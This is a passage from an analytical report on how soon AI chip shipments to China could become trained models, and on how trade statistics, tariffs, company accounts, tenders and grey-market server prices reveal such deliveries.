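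Two xAI models show how long the stage takes. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus was built to train Grok 3, which Elon Musk, the head of xAI, hoped to release by December. Training on the new cluster began around the start of September 2024, and Musk announced about four months later, in early January, that pre-training was complete. Grok 5 was still training at Colossus 2 in May 2026, according to the SpaceX filing, seven months after the site's first chips began running in October 2025. The training run itself may have been shorter than seven months, since developers also use new chips for experiments, older models and customers.

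### How much training a consignment allows

The number of chips determines which models a developer can train in the time available. ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If the chips deliver 35% of that for 90 days, the total is

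10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For comparison, figures in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* imply that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from 2025, and calls it the largest known training run.

| H200s in one run | FLOP in 90 days | Days to match GPT-4's compute | Days to match Grok 4's compute |
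|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 66 | 1,650 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 7 | 165 |
| 600,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1 | 28 |

With 10,000 chips, a company could match GPT-4's training compute in just over two months, but would need four and a half years to match Grok 4's. With 100,000 chips, the most the US licences allow one company, it could match Grok 4's in five and a half months. A single shipment the size of the summer delivery is therefore too small to train a new base model on the scale of Grok 4, unless the buyer combines it with chips it already has.

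The calculation assumes that every chip works on one run for the full 90 days. Keeping 10–20% of the machines in reserve, as Imbue did, would cut the total by about 9–17%. Using an 8-bit number format could nearly double it. The 600,000-chip row is a theoretical maximum, because the world's largest data centre in March 2026 had 690,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and chips spread over many sites are harder to use fully on one job.

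Developers also do not use all their chips for final training runs. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12% of research compute in 2025, excluding its video models. At that share, a developer with 10,000 H200s would use only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for final runs in 90 days. A company can still reserve a whole cluster for one run and do its experiments elsewhere or beforehand, so the share is a better guide to average use over a year than to how quickly a model could be trained.

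Better algorithms, by contrast, shorten training. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer using the best methods available a year after Grok 4 would need a third of its compute to match its performance. On 100,000 H200s, that would take 55 days instead of 165. The table therefore compares the size of training runs, not the abilities of the resulting models.

### From the end of training to release

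After pre-training, developers still have to post-train and test the model and prepare enough chips to serve it. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, about six weeks after Musk announced the end of pre-training. OpenAI took about seven months with GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. Stronger competition since then may have shortened the interval, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

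Announced release dates tend to be optimistic. Grok 3 came out about two months after its December target, and about five and a half months after training began on Colossus. An observer who relies on a developer's planned release date will underestimate conversion time.

Developers can start using a model internally well before release. They save intermediate versions during training, partly so they can restart after a hardware failure, and their staff can try these versions before the run ends.

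For now, the safest assumption is that Chinese laboratories, like American ones, release a model six weeks to seven months after training ends. Chinese laboratories might release sooner because many of them publish the weights, so they do not need enough chips to serve every user on the first day. However, Chinese rules also require developers to register public chatbots with the authorities, which can take time. A proper comparison would need the dates when training ended for many models in both countries. The delays in the two American cases above differ by more than five months, so differences between companies could easily hide a difference between countries.

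### Routes that avoid a long training run

The quickest way to turn new chips into a better model is to post-train an existing one. The amount of compute varies widely, but suppose a developer needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's total. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H200s would supply that in a week. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, because the model has to generate attempts before training can reinforce the successful ones. At 10% utilisation, the same work would take 23 days, and if the chips were installed as fast as xAI's, training could end six weeks after they arrived.

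Post-training is also well suited to rented chips. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, signed an agreement with SpaceX on 19 April 2026 and used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model. Cursor did not have to buy or install any chips for this. A Chinese developer with a strong base model and access to a foreign data centre could do the same, and import statistics would not show it.

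New chips can also speed up a run already in progress. Epoch AI considers it possible to add them partway through, with some engineering effort. Suppose a developer is three months into a six-month run on 10,000 chips when another 10,000 arrive, and the run continues during the month it takes to install them. Two months of work then remain, which the doubled cluster finishes in one. The run ends two months after the chips arrived instead of three. The developer could have finished this model without the new chips, so the time between their delivery and its release is a poor guide to how long a new model would take from start to finish.

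Some improvements need no training. Reasoning models such as R1 work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often solve harder problems if they can write more or make several attempts. A developer with spare chips can let an existing model do this as soon as the servers work. The model's existing abilities limit the gain, and if each question takes ten times as much computation, the same chips can answer only a tenth as many. A developer may accept that for a few valuable tasks, such as searching for weaknesses in software, long before it has enough chips to do the same for millions of users.

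Finally, a company can use the new chips to serve its customers, which frees its older ones for training. Serving is easier to start than training because a single server with eight chips can run many models without needing thousands of perfect connections, the requirement that delayed Imbue. The older chips are already installed, and the engineers know their faults. Chinese officials reportedly want the H200s used for training, but a company in a hurry may have good reason to train on its older chips instead.

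## Official trade statistics

Customs offices publish their figures soon enough to give warning before a long training run ends, but the figures are seldom detailed enough to identify AI chips. China's detailed import tables come out on average about 35 days after a chip arrives, when technicians may still be installing it, but normal monthly variation can hide tens of thousands of chips. The H200s that the United States licensed for China in 2026 are an exception. They have to pass through the United States, where a special tariff applies, so they leave an unusually clear record before they reach China.

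### From a customs declaration to a published figure

When AI servers cross a border, the trader files a customs declaration that lists their value, quantity, origin and commodity code. The code comes from the Harmonized System, an international classification of goods. The first six digits mean the same in nearly every country, and each country can add more. At the end of the month, the statistics office adds up the declarations under each code, publishes the totals and later corrects them.

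No international trade code is specific to AI chips. The code for an accelerator, the processor that does the AI calculations, depends on how the manufacturer has packaged it.

| Code | AI hardware it covers | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Bare processors | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and household appliances |
| 8473.30 | Boards and modules that carry accelerators | Memory modules and other computer parts |
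| 8471.80 | Accelerator cards declared as separate units | Other add-on units, including graphics cards for games |
| 8471.50 | Servers | Ordinary servers and other computers without a screen or keyboard |

An accelerator can change customs codes on its way to the customer, for example when a manufacturer mounts it on a board and then builds the board into a server. An analyst who watches only one code may miss part of its route.

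These categories are large. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that China exported $138 billion worth of computers, servers, memory modules and parts in the first half of 2026, or about $23 billion a month. Unit counts do not solve the problem, because one unit may contain several chips. *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, equates 5,000 to 10,000 modules with 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips, or eight chips per module.

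Published totals can also change. US agencies revise the previous month's figures in each new report, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis announced a revision of the goods figures back to 2021 in *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026). A shipment that officials first recorded in the wrong month may show up only after such a revision.

### How long the figures take

The Bureau of Economic Analysis published the US trade figures for May 2026 on 7 July, 37 days after the month ended. The August figures took 36 days, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, August 2026* (2026).

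Hong Kong publishes somewhat faster. Its Census and Statistics Department released *External merchandise trade statistics for October 2025* (2025) 25 days after the month ended, and its November figures after 29 days. *AI Supercycle Propels China's Trade With 111% Boom in Chip Sales* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Energy Connects, shows that China published its totals for May 2026 after only nine days.

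The table applies the formula for periodic data to a 30-day month. The rows marked "about" are based on the agencies' usual schedules rather than particular releases, and can be off by a few days.

| Series | Publication lag (days) | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, totals | about 1 | 1 | 16 | 31 |
| Taiwan | about 8 | 8 | 23 | 38 |
| China, totals | 9 | 9 | 24 | 39 |
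| China, by product and country | about 20 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Malaysia | about 20 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Hong Kong, totals | 27 | 27 | 42 | 57 |
| United States | 36 | 36 | 51 | 66 |

The publication delay for US export figures starts on the day the chips leave the United States, so the figures may come out before or after the chips reach China.

China publishes its trade statistics more slowly at the start of the year because it combines January and February in one release. *China's exports surge despite waning trade with the U.S* (Chan, 2026) reports that the 2026 release was published on 10 March. That release covered 59 days and came out ten days after the period ended, so a chip could take up to 69 days to appear in the totals.

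The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 caused much longer delays. The August 2025 figures, due on 7 October, came out on 19 November, 80 days after the month ended. A chip exported in August therefore took between 80 and about 110 days to appear in the statistics. Delays continued after the shutdown. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) moved the December figures from 5 to 19 February, and later moved the January figures from 5 to 12 March. An observer who relied only on US data would have lost more than a month of warning in the autumn and one or two weeks in early 2026.

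### One licensed H200 in the records

The chip manufacturer TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but a licensed H200 cannot go straight from there to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States. The bureau still presumes that it will deny applications to send the chips to China from anywhere else. Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must also test samples from it in the United States.

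The day before that rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on a narrow group of processors. The tariff defines them by limits on computing performance and memory bandwidth that correspond roughly to the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Imports for most American uses are exempt. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), also rules out drawback, the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

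U.S. customs officers can separate chips that owe the 25% Section 232 tariff from other computer hardware. Importers declare goods that owe the tariff under a special heading, 9903.79.01, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026). Exempt goods go under other headings. Anyone importing goods under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 has to declare whether the tariff applies, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

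The special heading may include chips that are not bound for China. The exemption for American data centres covers only those with more than 100 megawatts of new load, so H200s for a smaller data centre might also owe the tariff, unless they qualify for another exemption.

The chips are harder for the public to track, because importers enter their value under the ordinary code, together with other computers and parts. But US import statistics also give the duties for each code and country of origin. Computers and their parts normally enter the United States duty-free, and Mondaq notes that the government exempted them from its "reciprocal" tariffs from April 2025. A sudden rise in duties on such goods from Taiwan would therefore be a strong sign that H200s are on their way abroad.

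The US International Trade Commission's public data site, which hosts its *Tariff Database*, separates domestic exports from foreign exports. Foreign exports are goods made elsewhere that leave the United States essentially unchanged. An H200 that has only been tested in the United States counts as a foreign export, so an analyst can exclude American-made computers by looking at foreign exports alone.

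The next table follows a hypothetical H200 that reaches the mainland on 20 July 2026 after five weeks in Hong Kong. The US and Hong Kong publication dates are real, while those for Taiwan and China are based on their usual schedules.

| Record | Chip crosses the border | Figures come out | Days from arrival on the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | 11 May | about 8 June | −42 |
| US imports and duties | 13 May | 7 July | −13 |
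| Hong Kong's imports | 12 June | 27 July | +7 |
| US exports | 10 June | 4 August | +15 |
| Mainland China's imports | 20 July | about 20 August | +31 |

Taiwan's figures come out first but are the least informative, because they show only another shipment to the United States. AI-related goods make up 74% of Taiwan's exports, according to a report described in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The US duty figures are the earliest record that could point to a licensed H200, and in this example they come out 13 days before the chip reaches the mainland. They come out before it arrives only because the chip stops in Hong Kong. If it had gone straight to the mainland on 12 June, they would have appeared 25 days after its arrival.

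China records imports by country of origin, so an analyst normally has to look for H200s shipped from the United States under imports from Taiwan. The United States records exports by final destination, as far as the exporter knows it. The two countries' figures for the same delivery can therefore differ even when both are correct.

### How many chips would stand out

A delivery is visible if it raises a monthly figure well above its normal variation. A common threshold is two standard deviations, where the standard deviation, s, measures how far the figure typically lies from its average. If a chip costs p, the smallest number of chips that would stand out in a single month is

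N = 2s/p

US goods exports to Hong Kong give a rough idea of how much monthly trade figures vary. FRED's *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to Hong Kong* (2026) lists $5.27, $3.83, $3.04, $2.36 and $3.81 billion for May to September 2026. The average is $3.66 billion and the standard deviation is $1.09 billion, or about 30% of the average. Reuters put the price of an H200 for Chinese customers at about $27,000, as relayed by ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. At that price, about 80,000 H200s would have to arrive in one month to stand out, taking two standard deviations as the threshold.

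A single code contains less trade, so fewer chips are needed. The next table assumes that a code varies by the same 30%.

| Normal monthly trade under the code | H200s needed to stand out in one month |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 2,200 |
| $500 million | 11,000 |
| $1 billion | 22,000 |
| $5 billion | 111,000 |

The roughly 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received in the summer of 2026 were worth about $540 million at this price. They would stand out only if they all arrived in the same month under the same code, and that code normally covered less than about $900 million of trade.

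Five months are too few for a reliable standard deviation, and a single code may be steadier or more erratic than all exports together, so the thresholds could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Deliveries spread over several months are harder to notice in any one month's figure, but an analyst can add the months up. Random variation partly cancels out in the sum, so the threshold for exports to Hong Kong rises only from 80,000 chips for one month to about 200,000 for six.

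Tariff data should reveal much smaller deliveries. The duty on 10,000 H200s worth $270 million would be $67.5 million. Even the duty on 1,000 would be nearly $7 million, which could stand out if other duties on these goods from Taiwan are small.

Financial Express reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That averages $800 million a month, which is less than one standard deviation of US exports to Hong Kong. But if the chips entered the United States at their sale price, they owed about $600 million in duty.

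### What trade data revealed and what they missed

Large changes in the AI hardware business show up quickly in trade data. Energy Connects reported on 9 June 2026 that chips and computers accounted for about half of the growth in China's trade in May. US figures for December 2025 came out on 19 February, 50 days after the month ended, partly because of the government shutdown. 3DTested (2026), drawing on DigiTimes, linked the growing imports from Taiwan in those figures to AI servers. Both reports described flows worth billions of dollars, and neither identified a delivery of restricted chips to China.

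News organisations found the known deliveries to China in other ways.

| Flow | When it took place | When the public learned of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s in Chinese universities, laboratories and data centres before legal sales | By December 2025 | December 2025 | Dozens of documents |
| About 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent | Summer 2026 | August 2026 | People with knowledge of the deliveries |
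| About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | Unknown | November 2026 | Two people familiar with the matter |

The documents in the first row came from a Reuters investigation described in SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China*. They proved that the chips were in China, but nobody can calculate the detection lag without the arrival dates.

The Hong Kong stockpile stands out most for its size. At $27,000 each, its 600,000 H200s are worth $16.2 billion, yet CNA noted that nobody had previously reported the total. Tom's Hardware reported that a US trade official told Congress in mid-July that very few of the chips had shipped, so if most left the United States under licence, they should have done so after that. But US exports of all goods to Hong Kong from July to September came to $9.2 billion, less than the value of the chips alone.

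The stockpile and the export figures are therefore hard to reconcile. Some of the chips may have left in October, and the United States had not yet published that month's figures when the stockpile became known. Exporters may have named mainland China as the destination or declared a lower price. The chips may also have taken another route, or the sources may have overstated the number. The public total for Hong Kong is not enough to show which explanation is correct, but someone with access to the original declarations could check them.

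Hong Kong's own figures are even less helpful because the city trades so much. Imports rose from HK$517 billion in November 2025 to HK$576 billion in December, according to the Hong Kong government's *External Merchandise Trade Statistics for December 2025* (2026). That increase equals the price of almost 280,000 H200s. Imports in June 2026 were HK$693 billion, 45% more than a year earlier, according to HKCIEA's *External merchandise trade statistics for June 2026* (2026).

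### Chips that the figures leave out

Hong Kong belongs to China but is a separate customs territory, so chips stored there do not count as mainland imports. If developers can use the chips only on the mainland, the mainland figures are useful for measuring warning time because they record when the chips arrive where they can be used. The figures are misleading if developers use the chips in Hong Kong, which Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, says Chinese regulators permit. Adding the two territories' imports does not solve this problem, because chips that pass through Hong Kong to the mainland would count twice.

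Chips can also reach China through other countries. CNA's sources said small quantities of H200s had come through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no number. A rise in a transit country's imports is hard to interpret because many of these countries have large AI hardware industries. AI-related goods account for 47% of Singapore's exports and 43% of Malaysia's, according to the report in Insurance Business. The additional imported chips could be for a local data centre, a factory that builds servers or a buyer in China.

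False or missing declarations are a more basic problem. If a trader declares chips as something else, their value appears under the wrong code, and if nobody declares them, it appears nowhere. More frequent publication would not help in either case, and neither does the special US tariff, which reveals only chips that legally enter the United States.

Chips inside larger systems appear in the trade figures, but their number is hard to calculate. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on mainland China's unofficial market at the end of October 2026. Dividing that price by $27,000 per chip gives 33 chips instead of eight. Unofficial prices differ from the values on customs forms, but even an accurate customs declaration includes the value of the server's memory, networking and other parts.

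If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Malaysian statistics may show the hardware arriving, but not who uses it. This rental business could be much larger than licensed sales. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rule against such rentals might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion over the next year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were equivalent to $9.6 billion a year. The Jefferies estimate is only a forecast, and Nvidia expected other customers to make up for any loss. Still, the estimate suggests that an observer who watched only Chinese imports could miss several times as much computing power as the licensed trade provides.

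## Company accounts, tenders, licences and press reports

The press reported the first large deliveries of licensed H200s to ByteDance and Tencent 90 days before Nvidia disclosed how much it had sold under the licences. Reports of orders can appear months before the chips do, but the chips may arrive late, in smaller numbers or not at all.

The table lists the main sources from earliest to latest. The times are approximate because most come from one or two dated cases or from legal deadlines.

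| Source | When the public learns of the chips |
|---|---|
| Building plans and approvals | A year or more before arrival, if the chips come |
| Reports of orders | About 7 months before arrival, in the case of the H200 |
| Public tenders | 2–5 months before delivery |
| Prices on the unofficial market | Within days of a change in supply or demand |
| Press reports of deliveries | A few weeks after arrival |
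| Nvidia's accounts | 23–113 days after the sale |
| Tencent's and Alibaba's accounts | 49–141 days after the spending |
| Investigations by research groups | 7–14 months after the purchase |

### Orders, licences and testimony

The US government does not publish individual export licences, so outsiders usually learn about licences and orders when officials, suppliers or buyers talk to journalists. At the end of December 2025, Liang and Hsiao's *H200 exports to China point to controlled easing in US semiconductor policy* relayed a report that Nvidia intended to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to Chinese customers by mid-February. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, a US official responsible for enforcing export controls, told Congress that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

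Sizeable deliveries came only in the summer, about seven months after the order was reported and five to six months after the promised date. By then, ByteDance and Tencent had together received only about 20,000 chips, half the low end of the reported range.

Political approval is even weaker evidence than an order. By August 2025, the White House had said it would again license sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, in return for a share of the revenue. But Duffy (2025) reported in *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales* that Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet set up the rules it needed to restart sales.

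The following quarter was hardly better, with H20 sales of about $50 million, according to the AI company VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Kress told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

New export restrictions can block even firm orders shortly before delivery. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* quotes Kress on the quarter to April 2025, when new US restrictions stopped H20 exports. Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. Counting orders would have overestimated the quarter's supply by more than half.

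Some leaks are accurate. CNA cites a July 2026 report that Chinese officials had told several companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. News of the first deliveries followed about a month later, and by November several large companies had about 10,000 each. The July report was more accurate than the December one, perhaps because it was about Beijing's decision, the main remaining obstacle, rather than Nvidia's plans.

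The largest reported order has not yet been completely filled. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia. CNA puts their combined list price at over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. If most of them arrive, they could matter more than the licensed H200s, but the order alone does not show when they will arrive or how many the companies will use for AI training.

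Testimony can expose a false alarm quickly. Peters spoke nine days after the promised delivery date, long before company accounts could have settled the matter. But congressional committees hold hearings irregularly, and an official who knows the number of licensed sales may know little about smuggling or rented chips.

### Tenders and building projects

A tender is a public invitation to sell something to a buyer, often a government body, a university or a state-owned company. Under Chinese law, bidders get at least 20 days to prepare offers. The buyer then evaluates the bids, publishes the leading candidates for at least three days, and must sign a contract within 30 days of notifying the winner. Delivery typically takes another one to three months, so the first notice can appear two to five months before the chips arrive. Government buyers are also supposed to announce planned purchases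 about 30 days before procurement begins.

China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, invited bids for nearly 8,000 AI servers in April 2024 and named the leading bidders in May. A purchase of that size would be hard to overlook. But private companies such as ByteDance can negotiate directly with suppliers and don't have to publish their purchases.

Small purchases of restricted chips may go unnoticed for much longer. *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026), by the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, cites a study by the American research group C4ADS, which found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS published the study on 10 September 2026, 7 to 14 months after the purchases. Fifty-six chips fill only seven servers, so the study is better evidence that such purchases happen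 than of how many chips China has.

Approvals for new data centres can come earlier than tenders, but they are less reliable. In July 2025, Bloomberg News reported that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024. The developers planned to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Officials from the Biden administration estimated that all of China had about 25,000 such chips, so an analyst who assumed the developers had already bought theirs would have overestimated the number by a factor of more than four.

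Many Chinese data-centre projects have also opened late or stood idle. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. The rest had not necessarily failed, since projects announced in late 2024 had little time to finish. The magazine also cited claims in Chinese media that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused.

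Company plans can change within weeks. In September 2026, Alibaba announced that it would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported that by 19 November Alibaba's chief executive was warning that the company might lower its long-term targets because rules on access to computing power were changing.

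Building projects are more useful for estimating conversion time than for predicting arrivals, because a finished hall saves a year or more if chips arrive later. Observers should therefore keep tracking finished halls even after the original plan fails.

### Server prices on the unofficial market

Chinese traders also sell Nvidia servers outside official channels. Their prices can show a change in supply within days, because a seller with more servers than buyers has to lower the price or wait. Shanghai Metals Market collects quotes from traders, partly through the messaging app WeChat, and publishes some of them the same day.

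| Date | Price of an eight-chip H200 server (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4.8–5.0 |
| 24 August 2026 | 5.35 |
| 16 September 2026 | 5.70–5.78 |
| End of October 2026 | More than 6 |

CNA's source gave the last price and said it was about three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s would cost $216,000 at the official price, less than a quarter of the source's figure. The server contains other expensive parts, but most of the difference reflects how hard the chips are to obtain.

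An influx can lower this price if somebody resells the new chips, or if companies that receive chips officially stop buying from traders. The unofficial market is small enough for even a modest resale to matter. In mid-September, Shanghai Metals Market described offers totalling 422 H200 servers, or 3,376 chips. If a company put 10,000 more chips on sale, the number on offer would roughly quadruple. Traders might also cut their prices before any chips crossed the border if they believed that Beijing was about to release the stockpile in Hong Kong.

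However, prices did not fall after the known deliveries of summer 2026. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000 chips by 19 August, yet the price rose about 7.5% between 24 August and 16 September. The two companies presumably kept their chips, and demand elsewhere remained strong. Shanghai Metals Market also points to tighter controls on smuggling and an expected US rule against renting chips abroad. A rising price is therefore poor evidence that no chips have arrived.

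Prices for Nvidia's newer, banned Blackwell chips also depend heavily on enforcement. A B300 server with eight of these chips rose from about 4 million yuan to more than 8 million as Washington closed supply routes (Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*). By the end of October 2026, Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. A month later, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

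A fall in the price could likewise have causes other than an influx, and the next table suggests how to tell them apart.

| Possible cause of a fall in H200 prices | What else an observer would expect |
|---|---|
| Traders receive more chips | More servers on offer and smaller minimum orders |
| Large companies receive official supplies | Fewer enquiries from those companies |
| Traders expect Beijing to release the stockpile | Prices for later delivery fall before more servers are on offer |
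| Demand for AI computing weakens | Prices and rents fall for most types of chip |
| Buyers switch to newer or Chinese chips | H200 prices fall more than those of the alternatives |
| Beijing puts pressure on companies not to buy | Enquiries fall, while sellers have no more chips than before |

In mid-September, about 58% of sellers' offers were for 32 servers or more, while about 60% of buyers' enquiries were for fewer than ten. Used servers cost only 6.3% less than new ones. If new supply arrived, sellers would probably accept smaller orders and buyers would probably demand a larger discount on used servers.

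Asking prices can also mislead. Shanghai Metals Market's *5090 Complete Machine 620,000, H200 HGX Up 6%* reports that sellers in Hong Kong asked $6,200 for the RTX 5090, a graphics card, when deals were closing at $5,900 to $6,000. Quotes in yuan were still rising, so an observer who followed only quotes would have missed the first sign of weakening prices. Rents for servers with these cards had stayed within their previous range while the hardware became more expensive, so scarcity or speculation may explain the rise better than demand for computing.

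Some H200 sellers were also taking orders before they had the servers. One required buyers to order 16 or 32 servers for later delivery with every two they bought from stock, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Kunlunxin R200 Quoted at 2,650 Yuan, Domestic Inference Hits Low Price Range*. Several traders may offer the same consignment, and some may have nothing to sell. The price of a completed deal, with proof that the seller has the servers, is therefore much better evidence than a quote in a chat group.

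### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 25 October 2026 on 17 November, 23 days after the quarter ended (Financial Express, 2026). A chip sold on 27 July, the first day of the quarter, therefore appeared in the accounts 113 days later. If sales were spread evenly over the quarter, the average delay was 68 days.

The delay varies somewhat. NVIDIA took 24 days to report on the same quarter a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025) and 31 days to report on the quarter to 26 July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), which gives a maximum delay of 121 days. Observers can plan for these dates. For example, NVIDIA announced its November 2025 earnings call three weeks in advance (NVIDIA, 2025).

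Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when its customer gains control of the goods. Depending on the contract, this may happen when a carrier collects the chips or when they reach the customer. Advance payments do not count as revenue until then. If the customer is a distributor or server manufacturer, Nvidia records the sale before the chips reach the company that will use them.

Chips can therefore reach the mainland months after the date of sale, and some chips in the accounts may never arrive. A researcher quoted by The Vanguard USA said China had largely refused to accept Nvidia's licensed shipments before the company stopped them.

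Chips also take time to start running after they arrive. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the fastest recent example. Nvidia claims that the largest cloud companies needed about one month to bring systems of its newest generation, Vera Rubin, into production, half as long as the previous generation took. Those companies can prepare their data halls before delivery, but a Chinese buyer that doesn't know whether Beijing will approve the import may prefer not to spend money on a hall first.

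Accounts can also help check leaked numbers. At $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China would pay for about 89,000 H200s, so the stockpile of 600,000 reported in Hong Kong is as hard to reconcile with the accounts as with the export figures. Some of the stockpile may still belong to Nvidia, or Nvidia may have recorded the sales in another quarter. Analysts should not treat the 600,000 as confirmed sales.

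Nvidia's China sales were visible only because the company reported them separately. They made up about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Total revenue exceeded Nvidia's forecast by nearly $8 billion, so nobody could have inferred the China sales from the total.

Companies also publish guidance, a forecast for the quarter in progress. If guidance includes sales to a restricted state, the public can learn of them almost three months before the results. In its guidance of 26 August 2026, however, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the quarter in which it then earned the $2.4 billion, even though the press had reported the first H200 deliveries a week earlier. Companies often leave uncertain sales out of their forecasts, so the omission was not good evidence that no chips would arrive. Kress's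 statement in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping was more informative, because it described a decision the company had already made.

### Accounts of Chinese buyers and server makers

Chinese internet companies report later than Nvidia. Tencent's results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), came out on 18 November, 49 days after the quarter ended. Alibaba reported a day later.

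| Company | Period | Publication | Shortest delay (days) | Longest delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 27 July–25 October 2026 | 17 November | 23 | 113 |
| Tencent | July–September 2026 | 18 November | 49 | 140 |
| Alibaba | July–September 2026 | 19 November | 50 | 141 |
| Taiwanese server makers | Each month | By the 10th of the next month | 10 | 40 |
| Mainland-listed server makers | July–September | By 31 October | 31 | 122 |
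| Mainland-listed server makers | October–December | By 30 April | 120 | 211 |

The rows for server makers use the legal deadlines, but companies can publish earlier. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Quanta and Wistron must publish their revenue monthly, but the total covers customers around the world. Inspur, one of the largest Chinese manufacturers, is closer to the buyers but reports less often. Its October sales may not be public until its annual report the following April. Lenovo, listed in Hong Kong, usually reports six to seven weeks after each quarter ends.

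The buyers' accounts mainly show capital expenditure, which includes buildings, ordinary servers and Chinese chips as well as Nvidia hardware. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, up from 52.8 billion in the June quarter, according to Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The 10,000 H200s it reportedly received would have cost about 1.8 billion yuan, or 2% of its September-quarter spending, which is too little to be noticeable in the total.

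Alibaba's accounts are just as hard to interpret. Its capital expenditure of 50.5 billion yuan was 60% higher than a year earlier but a quarter lower than in the previous three months. 饶 reports that Alibaba attributed the increase to more computing capacity, more expensive components and more CPUs, the general-purpose processors that AI agents need alongside AI chips. Higher component prices can raise spending even if the number of chips stays the same.

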